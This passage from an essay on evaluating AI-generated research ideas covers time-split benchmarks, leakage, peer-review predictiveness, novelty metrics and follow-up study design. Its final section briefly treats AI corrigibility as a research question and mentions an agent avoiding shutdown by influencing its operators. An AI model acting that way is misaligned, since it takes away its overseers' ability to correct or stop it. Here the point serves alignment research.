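so among ideas that matched anything, the advantage of retrieval shrinks from 2.5 times to 1.3 times. Most of the original difference comes from whether an idea had a match at all.

The size of the retrieval ideas' lead depends on the similarity threshold. Nearly all similarities in this collection fall between 0.91 and 0.98. At a threshold of 0.93, almost every idea has a match, and the retrieval ideas score only 1.1 times as high as the others. At 0.965, they score 3.8 times as high. Jiang chose 0.96 partly because it separated the two groups well, so the factor of 2.5 is partly due to that choice, though retrieval led at every threshold tested.

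Jiang does not report having human readers check whether the matches contain the same idea, and acknowledges that the embeddings mainly capture similarity of topic. An idea that starts from a real paper will probably share the vocabulary and level of detail of other papers on the subject. A simple control would be to run the starting papers through HindSight. If they scored as well as the ideas derived from them, the scores would reflect the choice of topic rather than foresight.

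### Papers the model may already have read

A time split works only if the model was not trained on the later papers. Jiang requires the model's training data to end after the cutoff, "with a safety margin", but it should end before the cutoff. Llama-3.3-70B's data ran to December 2023, so the model may have been trained on papers from the first six months of the test period.

Jiang's main example of success comes from those months. One idea, an adapter framework for controlling text-to-image models, matched *IP-Adapter* (August 2023), a paper with 1,397 citations, at a similarity of 0.977. *IP-Adapter* describes a small add-on that lets an existing image generator accept pictures as well as text as prompts. The model may have reached the idea independently, but the match is not good evidence that it did.

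Both groups of ideas came from the same model, so leakage (test answers in the training data) would not automatically favor either. It could still favor the ideas generated with retrieval if reading a paper prompted the model to recall a later paper that built on it. Jiang could test this by counting only papers from January 2024 onwards, which would still leave two years of literature.

Storing AI ideas before the later papers come out is a safer approach. In July 2024, the Stanford group generated ideas on 23 topics from the call for papers of EMNLP 2024, a large language processing conference, and preregistered its analysis with a link to the stored ideas. After the conference released its accepted papers in October, the group planned to compare the quality of the papers and the AI ideas and measure how much the two sets overlapped.

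Si and colleagues do not appear to have published the comparison. Their June 2025 follow-up is about carrying out ideas. The EMNLP papers would have been an imperfect test, because presumably many were already written by July and some were already online. But the stored ideas are more useful now, since researchers could compare them with more than two years of work that began after the ideas were written.

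### Comparing proposals with a whole field

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared large sets of AI proposals with what entire research communities published next in four areas: machine learning systems, code generation, automated research, and world models (models that predict how an environment will change). Agents running on six language models searched the literature up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The comparison set was 11,566 papers from January to August 2026.

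Citation matching measures whether proposals and papers draw on the same earlier work. For a proposal and a paper, it divides the number of sources cited by both by the number cited by either. The final score is high only if most proposals resemble some paper and most papers resemble some proposal.

For idea matching, a language model summarises every abstract under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model compares each 2026 paper with the five most similar proposals and decides, under each heading, whether any of them agrees with the paper. Agreement counts for more under headings where it is rare. Each heading's weight is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of 2026 papers that agree with another 2026 paper under that heading. The weight is 2 if a quarter of the papers agree and 5 if 1 in 32 do.

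Zhong and colleagues set the human level by applying the same measures to the 2026 papers, comparing each with all the others in its area. The human level for idea matching was only 10.5 to 13.9 percent, depending on the area, because researchers in the same field mostly work on different things. The AI proposals averaged about 2.2 percent on idea matching, or 18 percent of the human level. On citation matching, they reached 26 percent of the human level.

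The human level doesn't show how well people would do at the agents' task. People writing the 2026 papers could read one another's new preprints, and some groups published several related papers, whereas the agents had nothing later than 2025. Zhong and colleagues accept this and call the human level a reference line. The human papers also had more possible matches, because each area had between 1,136 and 5,188 papers, while the standard AI sets had only 300 proposals. But when the researchers enlarged some AI sets to the size of the human one, matching rose only slightly and then levelled off.

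A comparison in the appendix suggests that a system needs very little foresight to reach the human level. For automated research, Zhong and colleagues also measured how well the 2026 papers matched the literature up to 2025. The result was 10.26 percent, compared with 10.53 percent when the 2026 papers were matched with one another. A system that submitted the old papers as its proposals would therefore reach 97 percent of the human level for idea matching. This isn't a fair comparison with the agents, because the system would submit 30,264 proposals, far more than any agent wrote. But it shows that idea matching largely rewards continuing existing lines of work.

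The AI proposals matched the earlier literature less often. The rate was 4.2 to 6.3 percent for those by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 10.26 percent for the human papers. This fits the Stanford reviewers' complaint that human ideas stayed close to existing research. Zhong and colleagues caution that the lower rate doesn't make the AI proposals more original, because some of the human overlap comes from groups continuing their own projects.

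Leakage seems to have had little effect. Four of the six models came out in 2026 and may have been trained on some of the comparison papers, while the training data of the other two ended in August 2024 and February 2025. If leakage had helped much, the newer models should have matched more human ideas than the older ones, but they reached 14 percent of the human level and the older ones reached 26 percent. The models also differ in other ways, so a comparison within one model is more convincing. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose training data ended in March 2026, did about as well relative to the human level on papers from after that month as on earlier ones.

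### Do models find the right problems?

Zhong and colleagues conclude that AI systems are better at finding the directions a community will work on than at turning them into concrete approaches. This would be encouraging for problem formulation if true, but the evidence is weaker than it looks.

One comparison used labels for the tasks and methods in papers and proposals on automated research. The most successful set of proposals, from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, covered tasks that made up 94.5 percent of the human task labels and methods that made up 91.1 percent of the method labels. Coverage of task-method combinations was only about half.

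But in that set, the experimenters had assigned each agent a topic, chosen according to how common it was in the literature, and the second half of the agents could also read the first half's proposals. When agents received only a description of the area, they covered about half of the human task labels, and ten tasks accounted for 94 percent of their labels, compared with 44 percent for people. Much of the agents' apparent skill at finding directions therefore came from the experimenters.

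The rest of the evidence comes from comparing the idea summaries under each heading separately. The table gives the percentage of 2026 papers with a match under each heading, averaged over the four areas and, for the models, also over four versions of the agent. The figures in brackets are percentages of the human level.

| Heading | Human papers | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
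| Problem | 24.3 | 6.4 (26) | 2.0 (8) |
| Motivation | 35.9 | 12.1 (34) | 2.7 (7) |
| Approach | 5.0 | 1.5 (31) | 0.2 (5) |
| Research plan | 5.0 | 1.1 (23) | 0.04 (1) |

Both models matched the problems in human papers much more often than the approaches, but human papers also agree with one another more often on problems. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that this explains part of the pattern. Relative to the human level, Llama 4 Scout did slightly worse on problems than on approaches, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did only slightly better. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell clearly further below the human level on research plans, but even on problems it reached less than a tenth of the human level of agreement.

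The same caution applies to the finding in *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* that AI ideas matched the human paper's problem far more often than its other parts. Two people given the same material might also agree on the problem far more often than on the rest.

### Rewarding agreement with the crowd

The main objection to time-split evaluation is that it rewards a system for predicting what researchers will work on and penalises it for asking questions they missed. Suppose a field has 1,000 questions worth asking, and researchers take up 100 of them over the next two years. A system that proposes questions picked at random from the 1,000 will match later work 10 percent of the time. A system that proposes half fashionable questions and half nonsense might match 50 percent of the time. The first system is more useful, especially since researchers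 were going to ask the fashionable questions anyway.

Jiang accepts that HindSight may undervalue revolutionary ideas and calls this an acceptable trade-off, because anticipating research trends is worth measuring even if it is only part of quality. An idea that scores 0 is not necessarily bad, since researchers may not have pursued it within 30 months or may have published it outside the ten topics. This is a fair defence of HindSight as a measure of anticipation, but it doesn't support Jiang's stronger claim that HindSight measures the quality of ideas objectively. One idea, a game-theoretic framework for aligning systems of several AI agents, received 8 out of 10 from the LLM judge but matched no later paper. Jiang says it was too broad to publish, which may be true, but a brilliant idea that nobody else had would also have scored 0.

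Zhong and colleagues are more careful about what matching means. They use "research taste" descriptively, for the choices a community makes, and say that a high match rate does not imply high quality, or a low rate low quality. Their results support this. Llama 4 Scout matched more human ideas than the other five models, yet reviewers gave its proposals the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched few human ideas but received the highest model rating, 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5. Llama's proposals may have matched more often because they were more generic.

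Zhong and colleagues also ran a blinded review to find out whether unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities. Eleven reviewers assessed 96 proposals and 96 papers from 2026, with two reviews for each. Proposals that matched a human paper scored almost the same overall as those that didn't (averages of 39.2 and 37.9). On expected success, however, matched proposals averaged 54.2 and unmatched ones 46.6, while the human papers averaged 70.7. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were "weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities".

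That conclusion goes too far. Each group had only 48 proposals, and if the scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, the 7.6-point difference would have a standard error of about 5 and could be due to chance. The comparison with human papers is also unfair because reviewers read the published abstracts, which often report results. One abstract in the 2026 collection, for example, reports that a method nearly doubled a model's speed on a small device. Reviewers who read such a result will naturally expect the project to succeed. The blinding was also weak, since reviewers labelled 86 percent of the AI proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39 percent of the human papers.

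The 48 unmatched proposals could also include several excellent ideas that researchers have overlooked and still have a mediocre average. Such ideas are presumably rare among human proposals too. One reviewer gave an unmatched proposal by Claude Haiku 4.5 an overall score of 75 and mistook it for a human paper. Researchers would have to carry out the most promising unmatched proposals to find out whether any are excellent.

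Time-split evaluation may also become circular. Zhong and colleagues note that some researchers had help from AI models on the 2026 papers. As more researchers get their questions from these models, AI ideas will match later papers more often because AI also suggested the questions in those papers.

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, compare models' choices with authors' own plans, so they don't have to wait for other researchers' work. They object to citation-based measures because citations take years to accumulate and partly reflect how visible the authors are. They gave eight models the goal and results of a recent project and asked them to choose between a next direction the project's authors had recommended and one from a similar paper. The 80 pairs of directions came from 19 papers published after the models' stated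 training cutoffs.

The models chose the authors' direction in both orders of presentation for 45.0 to 67.5 percent of pairs, and the other direction in both orders for 15.0 to 36.2 percent. In a small pilot where each person saw a pair in only one order, people picked the authors' direction in 58 of 95 choices, or 61 percent. With so much human disagreement, choosing differently from the authors is hardly an error, and Trehan and Chopra don't treat it as one. Always picking the direction whose text more closely resembles the project description would also agree with the authors in 80 percent of pairs, more than any model did. The test therefore reveals a model's preferences better than it measures the quality of its choices.

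### Comparing the kinds of ideas

Another way around the objection is to compare the kinds of ideas that people and models produce, which doesn't require matching individual ideas. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) did this in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, using 11,683 papers from three machine learning conferences and *Nature Communications*. For each paper, a language model extracted the main idea and identified four to eight earlier studies that had probably inspired it. Nine models then received the titles and abstracts of those studies, and each wrote a new idea with a motivation and a method.

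A language model sorted the motivations into seven kinds, such as a missing explanation, a contradiction or a risk of failure, and sorted the methods into another seven. Human and model ideas differed most in their use of "bridge" motivations, where the reason given is that separate lines of work need connecting. The question about false answers and internal signs of doubt has this kind of motivation. Bridges made up 12.1 percent of human motivations and 47.1 to 64.2 percent of the models'. Methods that mainly combine or unify existing approaches appeared in 5.1 percent of human ideas and 22.5 to 38.7 percent of the models'.

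The models' ideas were also less varied. On a scale where 0 means that every motivation is of the same kind and 1 means that all seven kinds are equally common, human motivations scored 0.926 and the models' scored between 0.550 and 0.758. Letting two of the models reason at length before answering reduced the variety further. For Qwen3-8B, one of the two, the share of bridges rose from 49.7 to 71.1 percent. Giving two models summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts didn't increase the variety.

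This study is more informative about problem formulation than most because it separates motivation from method. Between 35 and 52 percent of a model's ideas would need a different motivation label to match the human mix, compared with 21 to 39 percent for method labels. By this measure, models differ from people more in the motivations they give than in the methods they propose. IdeaTaste seems to show the opposite, but it checks whether a specific problem or approach recurs, whereas Chen, Zhao and Cohan compare general types. A model could work on the same problems as people but give a narrower range of reasons for studying them.

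The design probably exaggerates the difference between the AI and human ideas. The models were prompted to find gaps across several papers, which invited them to connect those papers. Chen, Zhao and Cohan found the same preference with other wordings, but the models still had to turn a handful of abstracts into one idea. The human authors had no such instructions and could start from a failed experiment or a surprising measurement. The language model that extracted the human ideas also searched for what departed from earlier work, which may have made those ideas seem less like combinations. Leakage would reduce the difference, since a model that had memorized the real paper would give an answer closer to the human idea.

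The human mix may not be the best one, either. It comes from papers accepted at selective venues, whose reviewers may have rejected many ideas that merely combined earlier methods. To tell whether the tendency to propose bridges comes from language models or from the task, someone would need to give researchers the same abstracts and prompt and count how many also proposed a bridge.

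## Following questions and hypotheses for years

To learn what becomes of an AI system's questions, researchers would have to record a set of questions when the system generates them and then follow every one for years. Comparing AI ideas with later papers doesn't show what happened to the system's own questions, including the many that resemble no later paper.

Nobody appears to have tracked the long-term success of questions written by language models. But there are decades of evidence about human artists, conference papers and grant applications, and much of it suggests that early judgements predict later success only weakly.

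### How to set up a follow-up

A prospective study begins before anyone knows the outcomes. The researchers save every question an AI system writes, along with the date, the model and the prompt, before anyone selects the best ones. They also save any ratings made at the time, which is especially important for LLM judges because a model released five years later may have been trained on text about the outcomes.

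The researchers then decide which outcomes to record and when. For the question about false answers and internal signs of doubt, they might check after two, five and ten years whether anyone has published an answer, whether an independent group has confirmed it, and whether later research depends on it. Fixing these outcomes in advance stops the researchers from choosing whichever measure makes the system look best. The people who check the outcomes shouldn't know which questions came from AI.

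The study also needs a comparison group of human questions from the same field and month. A 5 percent success rate for the AI questions is impressive if experts' questions succeed 2 percent of the time, but poor if they succeed 20 percent of the time.

Every question stays in the count, even if nothing happens to it, and a clear negative answer counts as a success. Recording why a question failed helps distinguish one that somebody had already answered from one that three groups tried to answer without making progress.

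Having to wait years for results is a serious obstacle. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that automate research, proposes impact as one of five dimensions for evaluating them. It also finds that greater autonomy is more credible where people can check results quickly than where validation is slow. Evaluations are likely to concentrate on the quick cases too, so questions that take a long time to validate would go untested.

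The closest thing to a follow-up of language-model ideas is a by-product of the Stanford execution study. Si and colleagues give three examples of projects that became paper submissions (Cai and colleagues, Duwal, and Roll, all 2025). These are examples rather than a full count, so 3 out of 43 projects, or 7 percent, is not a reliable submission rate. The executors also chose which projects to continue, presumably ones that had gone well.

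### Artists who looked for problems

In their 1960s study of art students, Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi observed how the students worked before their careers began and counted those who later gave up art, both of which are features of a good follow-up.

Each of the 31 students had an hour to choose from 27 objects, arrange them and draw the arrangement. According to The MIT Press Reader, about half settled on a plan quickly. The others picked objects up, rearranged them, changed materials and started again, some for as long as 50 minutes. Those who explored longer had more successful careers five years after graduation, based on questions about gallery shows, dealers, sales and museum collections. Eight of the 11 students who had explored least had left art.

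Eight out of 11 is 73 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 43 to 90 percent. According to HKU's account, about half of the 31 students gave up art, which would make the comparable number among the other 20 roughly seven. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7 percent of the time. This check is rough because the two accounts differ on how many students the researchers traced (27 in one and all 31 in the other). It also ignores the finer measures of success, which may give stronger evidence.

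Freeman (2009), in *Appendix: The Artists Project*, describes the project as largely experimental when it began in 1963, and its main purpose was to study various cognitive abilities. When researchers measure many things about 31 people, something will probably correlate with success by chance. A new sample would have been the best test. The researchers instead followed the same artists until 1981, which can show whether the pattern lasted but not whether it holds for other people.

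### Early scores and later citations

Conference reviews provide much larger samples. In 2014, NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Of the 166 papers that went through both reviews, the committees disagreed on 43, and each committee would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports much the same result from a 2021 repeat of the experiment.

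Seven years after the first experiment, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) checked whether the 2014 scores had predicted citations in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. They looked up all 414 accepted papers and found 680 of the 1,264 rejected ones by searching for title and author. They used the logarithm of each citation count.

| Papers | Reviewers' score | Correlation with citations | 95% interval |
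|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Quality | 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.15 |
| Accepted | Likely impact | 0.16 | 0.06 to 0.26 |
| Accepted | Reviewer's confidence | 0.25 | 0.16 to 0.34 |
| Rejected | Quality | 0.22 | 0.15 to 0.29 |

Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. But their result could also arise because accepted papers mostly have high scores, and a correlation shrinks when one of the two quantities hardly varies. If quality scores and citations correlated at 0.25 across all submissions, both followed bell curves, and the conference accepted the quarter with the highest scores, the expected correlation would be about 0.13 among accepted papers and 0.19 among rejected ones. Both figures lie within the intervals in the table, so reviewers may be no better at identifying poor papers than good ones.

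Another problem is that Cortes and Lawrence couldn't find 584 of the rejected papers. Some probably appeared under new titles, but others may never have appeared at all, and those failures are the most important ones for a follow-up to count. At the other extreme, one rejected paper eventually had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

Oddly, reviewers' confidence predicted citations better than their opinion of the paper did. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that clear writing makes reviewers confident and attracts citations. Another possibility is that reviewers feel most confident about popular topics, which also have the most researchers who could cite a paper.

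Grant review is a closer parallel to rating AI ideas than conference review is, because grant reviewers judge proposals rather than finished work. The largest body of evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose committees rank applications by percentile, with 0 the best. Two analyses of the same records reached opposite conclusions about whether the rankings predict anything useful.

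The earlier analysis, published in 2015, covered 137,215 grants funded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, was associated with 14.8 percent fewer citations (95 percent interval about 13.6 to 16.0) and 7.3 percent fewer publications. These figures compare grants that the same committee reviewed in the same year, adjusting for the applicant's publications, career stage, earlier grants and institution. This suggests that the committees were judging more than the applicants' reputations.

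Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, objected that the data included grants with scores too poor to win funding today. They reanalysed the 102,740 grants that had scored 20 or better. The scores explained less than 1 percent of the variation in productivity, a correlation of about 0.09. Given one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better percentile score only 54 percent of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17 percent produced no citations.

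Both analyses can be right. In Fang and colleagues' data, a grant at the 5th percentile received on average about 96 more citations than one at the 15th, but individual grants typically differed from their predicted counts by about 600. An agency that funds thousands of projects would benefit from choosing the better-scored ones, while a scientist choosing between two projects would learn almost nothing from their scores. The 96-citation difference may be too high, because Fang and colleagues could not adjust for the year of the award, and later grants tended to have both better scores and more citations.

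Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers identify the best fifth of applications and that the agency then choose among them by lottery. Whether that makes sense depends on how much reviewing costs and how much one trusts citations. A similar approach for AI-written questions would be to discard those with clearly bad ratings and spread effort across the rest, instead of concentrating on the top few. This assumes that ratings of AI questions are about as informative as NIH scores, which no one has shown.

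### How long to wait

A follow-up that ends too early may miss the most original work. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, counted 15 years of citations to 661,643 papers published in 2001 across all scientific fields.

They measured novelty by the journals that a paper cites. If no earlier paper since 1980 had cited a given pair of journals together, the pair was new, and it counted for more if the two journals had little in common:

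novelty = sum over new pairs of (1 − similarity)

Two journals are similar to the extent that other papers cite them alongside the same third journals. Only 11 percent of papers contained a new pair of journals. Wang and colleagues called a paper highly novel if its score was in the top 1 percent for its field.

One of their examples is a 2004 paper by Denk and Horstmann, who put a slicing device inside an electron microscope to image brain tissue layer by layer. The paper cited 19 journals, making 171 possible pairs, nine of them new. All nine linked a materials science journal with journals in fields such as neuroscience and cell biology. The method later became important for mapping the connections between neurons, but the paper was not among the most-cited 1 percent in biology until 2012.

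Over 15 years, highly novel papers had 57 percent higher odds than non-novel ones of reaching the most-cited 1 percent, which would raise a 1 percent chance to roughly 1.6 percent. They also had 15 percent higher odds of being among the least-cited tenth rather than in the middle of the range. Before the third year they were less likely than other papers to be highly cited, and their advantage at the top appeared only from the fourth year. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to show an advantage.

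To exclude trivial combinations, Wang and colleagues counted a new pair only if another paper reused it within three years. This weakens the result, because leaving out combinations that everybody ignored builds a little success into the definition of novelty. They also tested other definitions, but a follow-up study of AI questions should avoid such a condition altogether.

The modest advantage that unusual combinations had after 15 years may not carry over to AI ideas. Language models often justify an idea by connecting separate lines of research, and such ideas might score well on this measure. But a scientist who cites two distant fields has usually spent time learning about both, while a language model can connect them in a sentence.

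### Graffiti, fish oil and the missing failures

A few questions found with the help of computers are old enough that we know what happened to them. In the 1980s, the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz of the University of Houston developed Graffiti, a program that made conjectures about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Graffiti proposed inequalities between properties of graphs and tested them on stored examples. It discarded any that an example contradicted and was designed to avoid those that added nothing to earlier conjectures. Fajtlowicz then circulated conjectures to other mathematicians in a numbered list called *Written on the Wall*.

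Some well-known mathematicians took up these conjectures. Fan Chung proved one in 1988, showing that the average distance between points in a connected graph is never greater than the size of the largest set of points with no two joined. Another conjecture was that the number of colors needed to give joined points different colors never exceeds the rank of the graph's adjacency matrix, which is the number of linearly independent rows in its table of connections. Van Nuffelen had already proposed this in 1976, and Noga Alon and Paul Seymour disproved it in 1989. Mathematicians went on to study how far the number of colors can exceed the rank, so the conjecture belonged to a productive line of research even though it was false and unoriginal.

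The other famous case is from medicine. In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed a connection between two sets of papers that neither set discussed. One reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood flow to the fingers and toes is restricted, often have unusually thick blood. The other reported that fish oil makes blood less thick. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help these patients. In 1989, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah published a small controlled trial in which fish oil delayed attacks in patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease, but not in the others.

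Swanson made the connection himself, using database searches and a lot of reading, so this is not really a machine-made hypothesis. He and Neil Smalheiser later developed software to help others find such connections. The trial also doesn't prove that his paper had any influence, since doctors who already knew how fish oil affects blood could have thought of the treatment independently.

We can't calculate a success rate from these successes without knowing the number of attempts. Ten notable results would be 10 percent of 100 conjectures but only 0.1 percent of 10,000. Swanson published the connection that looked promising, and the count leaves out those he considered and dropped. Developers of later discovery software have often tested it by checking whether it can rediscover the fish-oil connection, which makes one success look like many.

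Graffiti's numbered list is more useful, because someone could check whether mathematicians proved, disproved or ignored each conjecture on it. This would give the rate of each outcome for the conjectures Fajtlowicz chose to circulate, though not for everything the program produced. A proof would still be ambiguous evidence of quality, since mathematicians settle easy conjectures soonest and some of the best ones stay open for decades.

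### How many questions a study needs

If success is rare, a follow-up has to be large. Suppose that 5 percent of human questions and 10 percent of AI questions succeed within five years. Researchers usually want 80 percent power, which is an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference if the true rates are as assumed. The number of questions needed in each group is approximately

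*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. With rates of 5 and 10 percent, *n* is about 435, or 870 questions in total. The study would expect only about 22 successes in one group and 44 in the other.

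| True success rates | Questions per group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 25% | 49 |
| 10% and 20% | 199 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 |
| 5% and 7.5% | 1,471 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,319 |

The first row matches the size of the Stanford sets from 2024, which had 49 human ideas and 49 AI ideas. A study that followed those ideas would probably detect a fivefold difference in success but not a twofold one.

The formula assumes that questions succeed or fail independently, so it underestimates the number needed if many are about the same topic. If each group has ten questions per topic and outcomes within a topic correlate at only 0.05, the number needed rises by 45 percent, from 435 to about 631. Covering many topics with a few questions each is therefore better.

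A model can write 435 questions in an afternoon, but collecting that many from experts would cost about $130,000 at Stanford's rate of $300 each. Paying people to pursue both sets, 870 questions in all, would cost nearly $2.5 million at Stanford's rates for execution and review, not counting computing costs. It would be cheaper to wait and see which questions other scientists take up, but most would probably attract nobody. The success rates could then be closer to those in the bottom row of the table, and the study would need thousands of questions.

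A follow-up could also test whether ratings given at the start predict success. If the correlation is only about 0.09, as it was between NIH scores and productivity, detecting it with 80 percent power would take roughly 1,000 questions. The execution study had 43 projects, too few to detect a correlation that weak.

### Fashion, publicity and obsolete models

The results of even a large follow-up study depend on how it measures success. Citations are easy to count, but they partly measure how many people work on a topic. A routine question about a popular model can get more citations in a year than a deep question in a small field gets in ten. Comparing each question only with others from the same field and year removes some of this effect, but it doesn't help when a topic becomes fashionable within the field or when papers cite a work only in passing.

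Publicity is harder to deal with, because a study can influence whether scientists take up the questions it follows. If a well-known laboratory announces 500 questions from its new model, scientists may work on some of them because of the announcement. But if the researchers keep the questions secret, the study can measure only whether other people reach the same questions on their own.

Random assignment can separate the two effects. Researchers would publish half the questions, chosen at random, and seal the rest in a dated archive. Suppose that after five years scientists have answered 8 percent of the published questions and 3 percent of the sealed ones. They would have answered about 3 percent of the published questions anyway, so publication accounts for the other 5 percentage points, which are arguably the best measure of what the system contributed. Researchers would need to split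 the human questions the same way and publish them just as prominently, without names, so that their authors' reputations don't affect the result.

Long follow-ups can't help anyone choose between current systems, because the models will be obsolete before the results arrive. This is the most common objection to them. A ten-year follow-up of the 2024 Stanford ideas, for example, would end in 2034. But the results would still be useful for checking the measures themselves. If blinded novelty ratings from 2024 predicted which questions mattered by 2034, researchers could place more trust in new ratings of new models, and if they didn't, researchers would have reason to doubt a decade of leaderboards based on such ratings. This kind of result should stay useful longer than any ranking of systems, because human reviewers change more slowly than models do.

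### When no experiment can decide

In some fields, including part of AI alignment research, no experiment settles whether an answer is right. One alignment question, for example, is what it would mean for an AI system to be corrigible, that is, to accept correction or shutdown without resisting. Researchers cannot test for corrigibility until they have decided what the word covers, and deciding that is much of the work. A study that follows such questions over time needs to measure outcomes other than experimental confirmation.

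One measure is whether other researchers adopt a definition that came out of the question. Counting papers that mention the definition has the same weakness as counting citations, because a catchy term spreads easily. A stricter count would include only papers whose argument would fail without the definition. Two readers could check this independently by trying to restate each paper's main claim without it. This takes far more work than counting citations, but a cohort of theoretical questions would produce few enough papers to make it possible.

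Another outcome is a theorem. Someone might prove that a certain kind of agent will always allow its operators to switch it off, or that no agent can have this property along with some other desirable one. An impossibility result should count as much as a positive one. However, a theorem may answer an easier question than the original. For example, a proof that assumes the agent cannot influence its operators leaves out one of the main ways an agent might avoid shutdown. The researchers should therefore write down at the start which assumptions an answer may rely on, and ask assessors whether the theorem relies only on those.

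A theoretical question can also succeed by clearing up a confusion. Two groups may argue for years about whether a system is corrigible before somebody shows that one group means "does not resist shutdown" and the other means "actively helps its operators correct it". The question then disappears or splits into two better ones. This might look like a failure if success is measured by citations, because people stop writing about the original question.

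A more direct test would begin before the follow-up, when researchers in the field would each classify 30 short descriptions of AI behavior as corrigible or not. Some years later, other researchers would classify the same descriptions after reading the work that the question led to, and a control group would classify them without reading it. If agreement rose from a kappa of 0.3 to 0.7 among the readers but stayed at 0.3 in the control group, the work probably clarified the term. Agreement can also rise because everybody has adopted the same mistake, so the test should include a few cases where a mistaken definition would give an obviously wrong answer.

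Experts would have to judge all of these outcomes, so the low agreement between reviewers of AI ideas is likely to be a problem here too. But the experts would be judging existing work and answering narrower questions than whether an idea is exciting. Philosophers and mathematicians have long evaluated each other's questions in roughly this way, though usually in retrospect and without keeping a list of the questions that led nowhere.
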